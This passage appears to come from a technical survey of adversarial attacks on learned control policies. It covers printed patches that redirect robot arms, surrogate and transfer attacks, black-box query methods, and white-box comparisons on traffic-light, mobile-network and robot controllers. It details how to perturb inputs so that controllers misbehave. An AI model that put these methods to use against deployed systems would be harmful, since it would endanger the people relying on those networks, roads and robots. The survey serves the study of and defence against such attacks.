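Ye and colleagues tested printed patches on a small robot arm, the SO-101. The user told the arm to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. With no patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to pick up the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when told to pick up the watch. With TRACO's patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials when told to pick up the bee. With a patch from the earlier attack in the same place, it did so in 4 of 15.

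Fifteen trials are enough to show that redirection is possible. If the patch had no effect, an 8-to-0 split in redirections between trials with and without it would occur by chance about once in 450 experiments. Ye and colleagues do not report a trial with a random printed patch, but random patches almost never redirected the robot in their simulations, so the printed patch probably did not work by luck.

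The trials do not establish that TRACO's patch is better than the earlier one. If the two were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 8 to 4, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 30% to 75% for TRACO and 11% to 52% for the earlier attack. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 50 trials per patch. Even the perfect score without a patch is compatible with a true failure rate of 18%. More trials would narrow these ranges, but results from one pair of objects and one position on the wall are weak evidence about other tasks.

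Han and colleagues used a different design on a larger arm, a Franka, which had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This reversal within a single run is good evidence that the patch caused the stop. But they report no test with an ordinary card in the same place, so the stop might not depend on the printed pattern. They also report no trial counts for the arm. Liu and colleagues report that both of their printed patches also disrupted a real robot's tasks, but they give no success rates or trial counts in the main text.

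### Changing the true state

Unlike a patch on a wall, an added or moved object can change which action is correct. The policy may then fail because it cannot handle the new situation. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* studies this in Overcooked, a simulated cooking game. The attacker can make three changes before the game starts, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot.

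PGD does not suit this problem, because the attacker can't add a third of an onion. The attack instead uses the gradient once, to estimate how much each permitted change would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions:

$$\text{effect}(\delta) \approx -\sum_t \frac{\partial \pi(a_t^* \mid s_t)}{\partial s_t}\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the kitchen and $a_t^*$ is the action the policy would normally take at step $t$. The attack excludes changes that often occur in ordinary play, then combines the remaining changes with the largest estimated effects. The estimate assumes that the added objects stay where they are and that the rest of the game proceeds as usual.

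Random changes were enough to cause most of the drop in score. For one group of trained policies, they lowered the average score by 74% to 96% across six kitchen layouts, while the chosen changes lowered it by 88% to 99%. In one layout, the score fell from 399.5 to 36.1 with random changes and to 5.0 with chosen ones. The altered kitchens were still usable, since policies retrained on such changes averaged 196 in that layout under attack. The original policies seem to have learned to cook only in a kitchen that looked the way it did in training.

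Xiao and colleagues altered the dynamics instead of the starting state. They changed the mass of simulated robots, or the friction and bumps of a simulated road, by up to 10%. A second learned policy chose the changes and was rewarded for bringing the victim close to a target failure state, such as a robot falling over. On a one-legged hopping robot, it brought the victim to within 0.0017 of the target, compared with 1.89 for random changes. The advantage was proportionally much smaller on the other two systems, where the distances were 5.76 compared with 7.91 for a running robot and 22.75 compared with 25.02 for the car.

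## Building a surrogate model when the victim's weights are hidden

Most of the attacks described so far use the victim's gradient, which requires its weights. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a model the attacker owns and can differentiate, and then apply it to the victim. The perturbation *transfers* if it also misleads the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a strict version of this attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate, has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients, and never queries the victim while computing the perturbation.

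### What each kind of surrogate requires

| Surrogate | Knowledge of the victim | Environment to train in | Queries to the victim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy retrained on the same task | The task, and sometimes the training method | Yes | No | Huang and colleagues |
| Clone of observed decisions | Recorded inputs and the resulting choices | No | No | *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* |
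| Clone of queried action values | Action values, supplied on request | No | Yes | Xiao and colleagues |
| Policy learned from demonstrations | Recorded runs of the task | Yes | No | Fan and colleagues |
| Network with random weights | Architecture | Only if the attacker trains it | No | Balakrishnan and colleagues |

Querying the victim lets an attacker choose its inputs and concentrate on situations where the decision is close, instead of relying on the inputs that normal operation happens to produce. The victim's responses may also contain more information than an attacker could get by watching. Xiao and colleagues train their clone on the victim's action values, which show how close each rejected action came to being chosen. An attacker who can only watch a deployed system usually sees just the chosen action.

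Fan and colleagues studied an attacker who has just 20 recorded runs of a robot doing its task safely. The runs need not come from the victim itself, but the attacker also needs a matching environment in which to train. The attack aims to make the robot break its safety rules, which the attacker doesn't know, and it works as follows:

1. Train a new policy on the task, along with a network $\hat c$ that learns to tell its observations from those in the recordings. The policy is penalised for reaching observations that don't resemble the recorded ones. After training, it becomes the surrogate $\hat\pi$.
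2. Use the recordings to fit a model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
3. At each time step, use PGD to find the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $\hat c\bigl(f(o,\hat\pi(o+\delta))\bigr)$, where $o$ is the true observation.

The network $\hat c$ measures how much a situation differs from the recordings, not necessarily how dangerous it is. Even so, in 12 of 15 combinations of simulated task and budget, the attack caused more safety violations than any other attack tested with the same access to the victim.

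### Why a perturbation transfers

To estimate how good a surrogate has to be, let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's margin, the amount by which its score for the current action exceeds its score for another. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by about $g\cdot\delta$. A white-box attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces it by about $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. An attacker with a surrogate also moves every feature by $\epsilon$, but takes the directions from the surrogate's gradient.

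Let $s_i$ be the sign that the surrogate gives for feature $i$. The margin then falls by

$$\epsilon\sum_i s_i g_i = \epsilon\Bigl(\sum_{\text{right}}|g_i| - \sum_{\text{wrong}}|g_i|\Bigr) = (2p-1)\,\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1,$$

where $p$ is the share of the gradient's total absolute weight that lies on features whose sign is right. The attack therefore keeps a fraction $2p-1$ of the white-box effect. The surrogate doesn't need to reproduce the sizes of the victim's gradients, but its mistakes cost more on the features that matter most to the victim.

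In the earlier two-feature example, $g = (0.6, -0.5)$ and the white-box attack removes $1.1\epsilon$ from the margin. If the surrogate has the second sign wrong, $p$ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and the attack removes only $0.1\epsilon$. To overcome the margin of 0.1, it needs a budget of more than 1 instead of 0.091. If the first sign is wrong instead, the margin grows by $0.1\epsilon$, so the attack strengthens the original decision.

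With only two features, a surrogate can make few mistakes, but with thousands it can be enough for its signs to match the victim's slightly more often than chance. By the earlier comparison with uniform noise, a white-box attack on an Atari policy with 28,224 equally important inputs moves the margin by 291 standard deviations. A surrogate with only 51% of the signs right keeps 2% of that effect, or nearly six standard deviations. With the 124 features of one candidate graph in the mobile network, a surrogate would need about 65% of the signs right to reach the same number of standard deviations.

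This result is derived for small perturbations rather than measured. It assumes that the victim's gradient is constant across the permitted set and that only one rival action matters. Neither assumption holds exactly in a deep network, and the first becomes less accurate as the perturbation budget grows.

The derivation also shows that perturbations computed on an untrained surrogate with random weights have, on average, no effect on the victim's margin to first order. Balakrishnan and colleagues give their black-box attacker the controller's architecture but not its weights, so the surrogate starts from random ones. If the attacker leaves it untrained, reversing the signs of the weights in its last layer gives an equally likely network whose gradient points the opposite way, so the first-order effects cancel when averaged over all random starts.

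An untrained surrogate can still do damage, as random noise can. Its perturbation may even do more damage than ordinary noise, because a graph neural network uses the same weights for every phone, so the errors are likely to push many phones' features in the same direction instead of cancelling. Without a test of the controller under random errors, it is unclear how much of the surrogate attack's 10% loss came from knowing the architecture.

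### The first transfer tests on policies

In their Atari experiments, Huang and colleagues ran the first tests of whether attacks transfer between reinforcement-learning policies. For each game, they trained five policies from different random starts with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C, and kept up to three of the best per algorithm. They then computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another, trained with either the same algorithm or a different one.

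The attacks grew weaker as the attacker knew less. White-box attacks did the most damage, followed by attacks computed on surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm, then by attacks computed on surrogates trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even the weakest of these three lowered the score significantly, especially at larger budgets. However, all the policies shared one network architecture and one way of preparing the images, so the tests don't cover an attacker who guesses those wrongly.

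Perturbations with an L1 limit transferred especially well. For most games and algorithms, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as white-box ones. This may be because an L1 attacker makes large changes to the few pixels with the steepest gradients. The surrogate's gradient then has to be accurate only for those few pixels, rather than have the correct sign for all 28,224 inputs.

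### Transfer between robot policies

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on controllers trained by *behaviour cloning*, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrated actions without receiving a reward. They compared five algorithms on simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square).

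For each surrogate they computed one fixed perturbation for all camera images, also called a *universal* perturbation. The computation resembles PGD, except that each step follows the sign of a gradient summed over the whole set of demonstrations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.0625 under the max norm. The table gives the victim's success rate on the two harder tasks. The last column gives the range over surrogates trained with the other four algorithms:

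| Task and victim | Random noise | Surrogate, same algorithm | Surrogates, other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, Vanilla BC | 72% | 2% | 1–47% |
| Can, LSTM-GMM | 83% | 48% | 11–57% |
| Can, Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 31–88% |
| Can, VQ-BET | 93% | 30% | 50–91% |
| Square, Vanilla BC | 64% | 7% | 4–63% |
| Square, LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0% | 0–4% |
| Square, Diffusion Policy | 96% | 12% | 87–93% |
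| Square, VQ-BET | 68% | 10% | 22–47% |

The fifth algorithm, Implicit Behavior Cloning, is missing as a victim because it almost never completed either task even without an attack.

Perturbations clearly transfer between algorithms, but an attacker who can't test them on the victim will find it hard to predict how well. Kalra and colleagues conclude that surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm generally work best. On these two tasks, that was true when the victim was Diffusion Policy or VQ-BET. But against Vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM, perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy did at least as much damage as those computed on a surrogate trained with the victim's algorithm.

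Transfer can also work in only one direction. On Square, perturbations computed on Diffusion Policy cut Vanilla BC's success rate to 4%, while those computed on Vanilla BC left Diffusion Policy's at 93%. The derivation allows for this because $p$ weights the signs the two models share by the victim's gradient, so $p$ can differ when the models swap roles even though they share the same signs either way. A victim with larger margins is also harder to flip.

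On Lift, transferred attacks had almost no effect on Diffusion Policy or VQ-BET. The largest reported reduction on that task was 88%, when LSTM-GMM's success rate fell from 95% to 11%. But random noise alone lowered it to 41%, so noise accounts for more than half of the drop. The random baseline is a little weak, because uniform noise rarely changes a pixel by the full amount allowed, while gradient-sign steps tend to push pixels to that limit.

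All five algorithms used the same type of image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into internal features. Kalra and colleagues do not establish whether the attacks transfer because the encoders are of the same type or because the policies learned similar behaviour.

### Cloned applications in a mobile network

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, the attacker builds a surrogate only by observing the victim application. A malicious application with access to the shared database records the victim's inputs and the label it outputs for each. The attacker trains several networks on these pairs and keeps the one that best predicts the victim's labels on held-out inputs.

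The first victim is the spectrogram-based interference classifier that Chiejina and colleagues attacked with knowledge of its weights. The clones learned from 3,000 spectrograms and the victim's labels for them. The researchers then tested each clone with FGSM, both to perturb each spectrogram separately and to build one universal perturbation:

| Clone's architecture | Agreement with the victim | Victim's accuracy, separate perturbations, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Victim's accuracy, universal perturbation, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
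|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

There are only two classes, so guessing would be right half the time. Knowing the architecture was a large advantage when the attacker perturbed each spectrogram separately. With a universal perturbation, the DenseNet clone did almost as well, although a budget of 0.5 is half the full range of a pixel.

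A clone's agreement with the victim is a poor guide to how well its perturbations will transfer. The ResNet clone gave the same label as the victim 98.8% of the time, yet its universal perturbation was weaker than the single-layer clone's. The attack depends on how the score changes around an input, but labels only show which side of a decision boundary the input is on. This method chooses the clone with the highest agreement, so it may not choose the best one for the attack.

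The attacker was also limited by time. The application has to decide within a second, but computing one FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet, so an attacker working image by image would miss 64.5% or 87.5% of the spectrograms. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because it is computed in advance. On the radio testbed, it made the application fail to detect a jammer, so the base station kept a fixed transmission setting when it should have adapted, which increased errors and reduced throughput.

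The second victim saves power by switching cells on and off. It is also a classifier that picks one of six switching commands from data on how busy the cells are, but its output controls the network directly. At a budget of 0.5, a universal perturbation from the MobileNet clone produced the attacker's chosen command in 69% of attempts and some wrong command in 90%. The rates for the DenseNet clone were 32% and 64%, although it agreed with the victim 99.4% of the time. In a network emulator, switching off two of the six smaller cells at a busy time sent their users to the larger overlapping cells and reduced throughput.

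Neither victim was trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave such controllers to future work. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer between intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning, but those detectors label network traffic rather than control a system. The study measures how often they miss attacks, not what happens to a network over a run.

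### Attacks without a copy of the policy

An attacker who can query the victim may not need a surrogate model. Xiao and colleagues estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. They query the victim with one input raised slightly and again with it lowered by the same amount, compare the outputs, and repeat for every input. Each gradient takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for the Atari images and 600 for the mobile network's 300 RSRP readings. The victim also has to return scores or probabilities, not just the chosen action. A version that samples only the most promising pixels was still too slow to attack every frame in real time, but it was fast enough for their method of reusing one perturbation across frames.

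Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, use the queries to learn how perturbations affect the victim's reward. A generator network perturbs the camera images, the victim acts on them, and the attacker records the actions and rewards. The attacker uses these records to train a *shadow critic*, which estimates the long-run reward from the perturbed image and the victim's action. The attacker then differentiates through the critic to train the generator to lower the reward. A learned simulator of the environment supplies extra training data, so the attacker needs fewer real runs.

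The generator needs no more queries once it is trained. With a budget of 8/255, it lowered the average reward on a simulated running task to 1.6, compared with 151 under PGD using the victim's own weights. The attacker must be able to run the victim many times beforehand and see its rewards.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider attackers who can't train any surrogate policy because they can't use the training environment, query the victims or see the victims' actions. The attackers target teams of cooperating policies and try to make the team members disagree about what is happening.

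In the *Misalign* attack, the attacker can read and alter the team's observations. The attacker trains a network to predict each member's observation from everyone else's, then uses PGD to find perturbations that maximize the prediction error. This calculation doesn't use any policy. The resulting inconsistent observations can disrupt coordination. In StarCraft battles, for example, soldiers need to fire at the same weakened enemy, but they spread their fire if each sees a different enemy as the weakest.

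The *Hadamard* attack is for an attacker who can't even read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each member's observation, chosen so that any two patterns are perpendicular. With four features, two members might receive

$$\epsilon\,(1, 1, 1, 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon\,(1, -1, 1, -1).$$

The products of matching entries add up to zero, so the two observations shift in unrelated directions.

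Andam and colleagues tested Misalign and the Hadamard attack on 22 simulated tasks. In 6 of the 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two matched or beat an attack that used a clone of the policy. Misalign also beat the clone-based attack at many budgets in five of the six StarCraft tasks. The Hadamard attack was less consistent, and in three of the StarCraft tasks it was hardly better than random noise. The noise baseline was hard to beat because it used whichever of several kinds of noise did the most damage at each budget.

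The clone in these comparisons learned from only 5,000 steps of recorded play and might have performed better with more data. Misalign worked with as few as 1,000 steps of observations. It depends on several policies observing overlapping parts of the same environment, and it became less effective in the food-gathering and warehouse tasks when each agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The mobile-network controller is a single policy that makes every assignment, so an attacker could not use Misalign to make it conflict with teammates.

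## How surrogate attacks compare in strength with white-box attacks

To find out how much strength an attacker loses by working without the victim's weights, a tester has to run a surrogate attack and a white-box attack on the same victim with the same budget. The comparison also needs random noise of the same size, because noise shows how much damage an attacker could do with no model at all. If $D$ is the damage from each source, the surrogate keeps the following share of the white-box attack's advantage over noise:

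$$\frac{D_{\text{surrogate}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{white-box}} - D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At a share of 1 the weights add nothing, and at 0 the surrogate does no better than noise.

### An untrained surrogate in the mobile network

In the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows the controller's processing chain and network architecture but not its weights, so the surrogate uses random weights. With a budget of 9 decibels, this attack cut the coverage rate by about 10%, while the white-box attack cut it by about 13%. The gap widens at larger budgets.

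At 9 decibels, the surrogate attack did 77% as much damage as the white-box attack, which is more than random weights should achieve. By the sign-agreement rule derived earlier, an attack that keeps 77% of the white-box effect must have the right sign on about 88% of the gradient's total magnitude, while an untrained network averages 50%. Coverage need not fall in proportion to the controller's margins, and some random networks may match the signs better than others. Still, a figure this high suggests that much of the damage came from the size of the false readings rather than their direction.

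Nobody can calculate how much of the white-box attack's advantage over random noise the surrogate attack keeps, because the controller has not been tested under random errors of 9 decibels. If the controller lost 4% of its coverage to noise alone, the surrogate would keep two-thirds of that advantage. If it lost 9%, the surrogate would keep a quarter, and at 10% it would keep nothing.

Uniform noise would be too weak for this test. Andam and colleagues include a fairer version, which moves every input by the full budget in a random direction.

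If the surrogate attack is mostly noise, that could also explain why it falls behind the white-box attack at larger budgets. Once false readings have thoroughly scrambled the assignment of phones to cells, bigger errors can't scramble it much further, but an attacker with the true weights can keep moving phones to the target cell. The difference at 9 decibels may be due to chance, since it is only three percentage points and comes from five simulated deployments.

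In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) compared surrogate attacks with Gaussian noise on three simple games, Cartpole, Space Invaders and Pong. They recorded 500 episodes of trained policies playing the games and trained a network to predict the next action from recent observations and actions. Its predictions were right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the game. On Cartpole, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on this network changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same L2 length did. But in all three games they lowered the score by little more than the noise did, perhaps because many of the new actions were nearly as good as the old ones.

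Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks weakened as a game went on. They suggest this happened because the clone had learned only from situations the policy normally visits, so it became less reliable once the attack had pushed the policy into unfamiliar ones.

They also claim that earlier attacks on policies did little more damage than random noise. That claim is too broad. The Walker2d robot tested by Zhang and colleagues, for example, hardly suffered from noise but lost most of its reward to the strongest white-box attack. Policies differ in how well they withstand noise, so a tester has to measure its effect on the particular victim. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) found that small uniform noise was enough to harm ordinary Atari policies. They therefore attacked only policies already hardened against noise, so that they could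 attribute any further damage to transfer.

### A traffic controller with only one harmful direction

Saleh and colleagues give the fullest set of baselines. The policy they attack controls the traffic lights at a simulated intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, it uses 16 features to choose one of eight light settings. The features are the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. With no attack, vehicles wait about 5 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

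The attacker can only add imaginary vehicles to the queues on one of the four roads, which changes two of the 16 features because the road has two lanes. To build a surrogate, the attacker records that road's features and the light settings, which anyone can see, over two ordinary episodes. This surrogate predicts 79% of the controller's choices, while one that also uses data from the other roads predicts 99%.

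The table gives average waiting times when the attacker can add up to ten vehicles per lane. The white-box comparison was a separate experiment with ten random traffic seeds, whereas the others used eight.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Eight seeds | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 s | |
| Surrogate, 79% accurate | Own road and the lights | 15.4 s | 16.4 s |
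| Surrogate, 99% accurate | All roads and the lights | 16.7 s | |
| Always report the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s | |
| White-box, inflation only | The weights | | 17.0 s |
| White-box, any feature, up or down | The weights | | 56.4 s |

In the two experiments combined, the surrogate attack keeps about nine-tenths of the white-box attack's advantage over random inflation, but so does an attacker with no model who reports the longest permitted queue at every step.

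The budget explains why knowing the controller's weights adds little. The attacker can add between 0 and 10 to each of two lanes' queue counts. PGD raises a count to its limit if the gradient is positive and leaves it unchanged if the gradient is negative, since the projection removes any decrease. If its steps can cover the full range, PGD therefore tends to inflate both counts fully, only the first, only the second, or neither. A white-box attacker has the same four choices. A controller that gives more green time to longer queues will nearly always make the other roads wait longer if both queues look longer, and anyone can guess this without seeing the weights. Knowing the weights helps only in the few cases where inflating both counts is a mistake.

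Measurements of the lights support this account. At ten vehicles per lane, the attacker's road received 66% of the green time instead of 46%, and the lights changed less often. Vehicles on the other three roads waited 14.8 seconds instead of 3.2, while the wait on the attacker's road fell slightly.

Random inflation changes the counts in the same direction but did much less damage, probably partly because its false counts are smaller on average. If they are spread evenly between zero and the limit, they average half the limit. With a limit of 20 vehicles, random inflation raised the average wait to 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always reporting ten extra vehicles.

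Knowing the weights helps an unrestricted attacker far more than an inflation-only one. With 16 features that can each go up or down, the permitted set has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ corners, and an attacker can't find the worst one by common sense. The unrestricted attack made the controller slower than the fixed timetable, which none of the inflation-only attacks did, even with 20 vehicles per lane. For an attacker who has the weights, wider access raised the result from 17.0 to 56.4 seconds. There is no result for a surrogate with the same access, so it is unknown how much of that increase a surrogate could have achieved.

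Attacks using the two clones did similar damage, although one clone predicted the controller far more accurately than the other. A clone that mispredicts one choice in five can still capture the fact that a longer queue attracts more green time. At 20 vehicles per lane, the less accurate clone's attack did slightly more damage, producing an average wait of 27.2 seconds compared with 26.7. A test on 16 seeds did not establish that the two attacks were equivalent to within 2 seconds at either budget. At 10 vehicles, the less accurate clone's attack was weaker by 1.5 seconds, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 2.3.

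Saleh and colleagues describe the surrogate attack and the inflation-only white-box attack as statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equally strong. Their results are close enough that any advantage from access to the weights is probably small compared with the 11 seconds that either attack adds.

The amount of damage the surrogate attack does is less certain than the gap between it and the white-box attacks. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack on five newly trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual controllers ranging from 10.0 to 13.3. The main victim's average wait under attack was 15.4 seconds, longer than that of any of the five, and the attack added about 50% more delay to its average wait than to theirs. Saleh and colleagues contradict this experiment when they describe the paper's limitations,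 writing that every result comes from one trained controller and that others remain to be tested. The five new controllers faced only the surrogate attack, so the comparison with white-box attacks is based on a single victim.

### A better objective with less access

In the traffic study, the surrogate and white-box attackers have the same kind of limit and similar objectives. Fan and colleagues compare attackers who also differ in their objectives. Their attacker, described earlier, works from 20 recorded runs of a safe controller and pushes the victim towards situations with a high learned score $\hat c$, meaning situations unlike those in the recordings.

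The attacks target five simulated controllers trained to earn reward within safety limits. Two drive a car and two fly a drone. For each vehicle, one controller must circle without crossing a boundary, and the other must travel along a corridor without leaving it or speeding. The fifth drives on a road with a speed limit. Fan and colleagues measure damage as *cost*, the number of steps per run on which the controller breaks a rule. Runs last up to 300 steps, or about 1,000 on the road.

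Without an attack, the average cost was close to 1 for the circling car and below 0.2 for the other tasks. At the largest budget shown for each task, the attack raised it to 125 for the circling car, 257 for the running car, 256 for the running drone, 55 for the circling drone and 12 for the road task. In the road task, the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen little sign of the attack.

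Each victim was attacked at three budgets, for a total of 15 conditions. The attack did more damage than every baseline with the same access in 12 of them, but the only such baselines were two kinds of random noise. In the other three conditions, noise did more damage. These were the running car at the smallest budget and the running drone at the two smaller ones. Fan and colleagues also used the same 20 recordings to build tougher baselines, which push the victim towards any situation statistically far from the recorded ones. The attack using the learned score did better than the best of these in 9 of 12 conditions.

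In 7 of the 12 successful conditions, the attack also beat two attacks that use the victim's own critics. One tries to raise the predicted future cost, and the other the predicted future reward. Both critic attacks and four of the victims come from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). The critic attacks were weaker despite having 60 search steps compared with 25, so search length is unlikely to explain the difference.

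Beating them is not the same as beating the best white-box attack, however. An existing critic was a poor guide in Zhang and colleagues' robot tests too. Fan and colleagues' own results include a stronger comparison, in which the attacker keeps the learned score but takes the gradient through the victim instead of the surrogate. They also trained versions of the score with shuffled labels, so that it no longer distinguished safe recordings from anything else. The table combines two sets of runs at $\epsilon = 0.10$ and gives the average cost:

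| Task | Random noise | Victim's gradient, shuffled score | Surrogate, learned score | Victim's gradient, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling car | 39.1 | 52.8 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Running car | 34.0 | 49.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Circling drone | 11.7 | 14.9 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Running drone | 128.8 | 83.9 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

The attacks in the last two columns use the same objective but have different access to the policy. The gap between them ranges from negligible to very large within one family of tasks. The surrogate attack keeps 94% of the white-box attack's advantage over noise on the circling car, 68% on the running car, and 55% on the circling drone. On the running drone, the surrogate attack does less damage than noise, while the white-box attack does twice as much damage as noise.

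The two middle attack columns show how much the objective matters. On three of the four tasks, a surrogate with the learned score did more damage than the victim's own gradient with a meaningless score. The surrogate figures average 50 runs and the others 20, so small differences mean little. For the circling car, for example, uniform noise gave 39.1 in one set of runs and 48 in the other. Costs for the circling drone are harder to interpret, because at larger budgets it often ends its run early and has fewer steps on which to break a rule.

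A simple extension of the sign-agreement rule shows how the trade works. Suppose that the attacker's objective would give the right sign for a share $a$ of the features if the attacker had the victim's weights, where the right sign is the one that increases the real harm. Suppose also that the surrogate preserves a share $b$ of the signs. If the two kinds of error are independent and all features matter equally, the attack keeps

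$$(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

of the greatest possible first-order effect. With a good objective and a mediocre surrogate, say $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, that is 48%. A white-box attacker has $b = 1$, but with a poor objective of $a = 0.6$ keeps only 20%. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in their effects, but the formula shows why perfect access to the victim can't make up for aiming at the wrong thing.

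*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reached a similar result with a different method. Its attacker is trained by reinforcement learning and needs no gradients from the victim, but it did more damage than Robust Sarsa, which cut the reward to less than a tenth of its normal value in the example shown.

Fan and colleagues' result of 12 out of 15 may come from a favourable sample. They also attacked other independently trained victims on the car and drone tasks, with the same kinds of budget. The attack beat matched noise in 19 of 33 conditions when it used recordings of the victim itself, and in 25 when it used recordings of a different controller. Much of the shortfall came from the running car, which breaks its rules so rarely that training sometimes failed to produce a useful score. Recordings from another controller could fix this,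 so the attacker needs recordings of some safe controller for the task, but not necessarily of the victim.

#### The mobile robot

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. Software compresses each camera image to 128 numbers and adds the measured speed and turning rate. The policy uses these to choose the throttle and steering. The attack changes each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1 inside the software, so it is a digital attack on a real robot.

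Each trial was a segment of 300 steps. The cost was the percentage of steps on which the robot broke a limit on speed or turning. If the robot left the track, every remaining step also counted.

| Objective | Access | Left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Learned score | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Learned score | Victim's gradient | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
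| Largest change in action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in action | Victim's gradient | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Largest change in action probabilities | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Higher predicted cost | Victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |

The surrogate keeps 77% of the white-box advantage over noise with the learned score, and 35% with the simpler objective of changing the action as much as possible. With the victim's gradient, both objectives made the robot leave the track every time. The white-box results therefore can't show which objective is more harmful in itself, but the learned score's advantage with the surrogate seems to come from better transfer. One plausible reason is that the learned score targets a particular kind of change, such as more speed, which similar inputs would produce in most policies for the same track. The largest possible change in action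 may depend more on peculiarities of the surrogate.

The attack that used the victim's critic failed for a different reason. The critic's prediction hardly changed within the perturbation budget, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle, which slowed the robot, so access to this part of the victim was of little use.

The robot results are good evidence that the surrogate attack works, since it drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments and neither noise nor normal driving did. They are weaker evidence of the exact gap between the surrogate and white-box attacks. The drop from 81.9% to 65.2% could be chance ($p = 0.24$), but with only five white-box segments the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Fan and colleagues also ran the segments over four sessions without alternating the attacks, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected the pooled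 averages. The learned score beat the other surrogate attacks in all four comparisons made within a single session.

### What determines the size of the gap

Surrogate attacks are nearly as strong as white-box attacks when the attacker can work out the harmful direction without using the victim model. Limits on access can make this easy, as they did for the traffic reports. A surrogate can also supply the direction if it has learned to use the inputs in much the same way as the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the surrogate only needs to have learned a related task, and need not share the victim's decision boundary or even produce the same kind of output. Some of their surrogates predict a game's next frame or future score, and perturbations computed on these significantly harmed the policy playing the game.

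Testers can also measure the gap as the extra perturbation budget a surrogate attack needs to match the effect of a white-box attack. For the interference classifier in a mobile network, *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* reports a difference of 0.09 in $\epsilon$ and describes the two attacks as comparable. Whether 0.09 is small depends on the budget at which the white-box attack starts to work. Chiejina and colleagues' white-box attack reduced the same kind of classifier to zero accuracy at a budget of 0.1, so an extra 0.09 would nearly double that budget.

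Surrogate attacks are even weaker relative to white-box attacks when the attacker can alter many features in either direction and the surrogate's gradient is a poor match for the victim's. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and every attack was weaker when it used a surrogate policy trained in the same environment than when it had full access to the victim. They attribute this to mismatched gradients and to overfitting, in which a perturbation exploits details of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Because of overfitting, extra PGD steps, which normally strengthen a white-box attack, may have no effect on a surrogate attack or even weaken it.

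A larger perturbation budget can widen or close the gap between surrogate and white-box attacks. The gap widened in the mobile network, as would be expected if the untrained surrogate's gradients gave no useful direction for the perturbation. Fan and colleagues' surrogate attack on the running drone reached a cost of 66 at $\epsilon = 0.10$ and 256 at $\epsilon = 0.20$. A run has only 300 steps, so a white-box attack could not have raised the cost much further at the larger budget.

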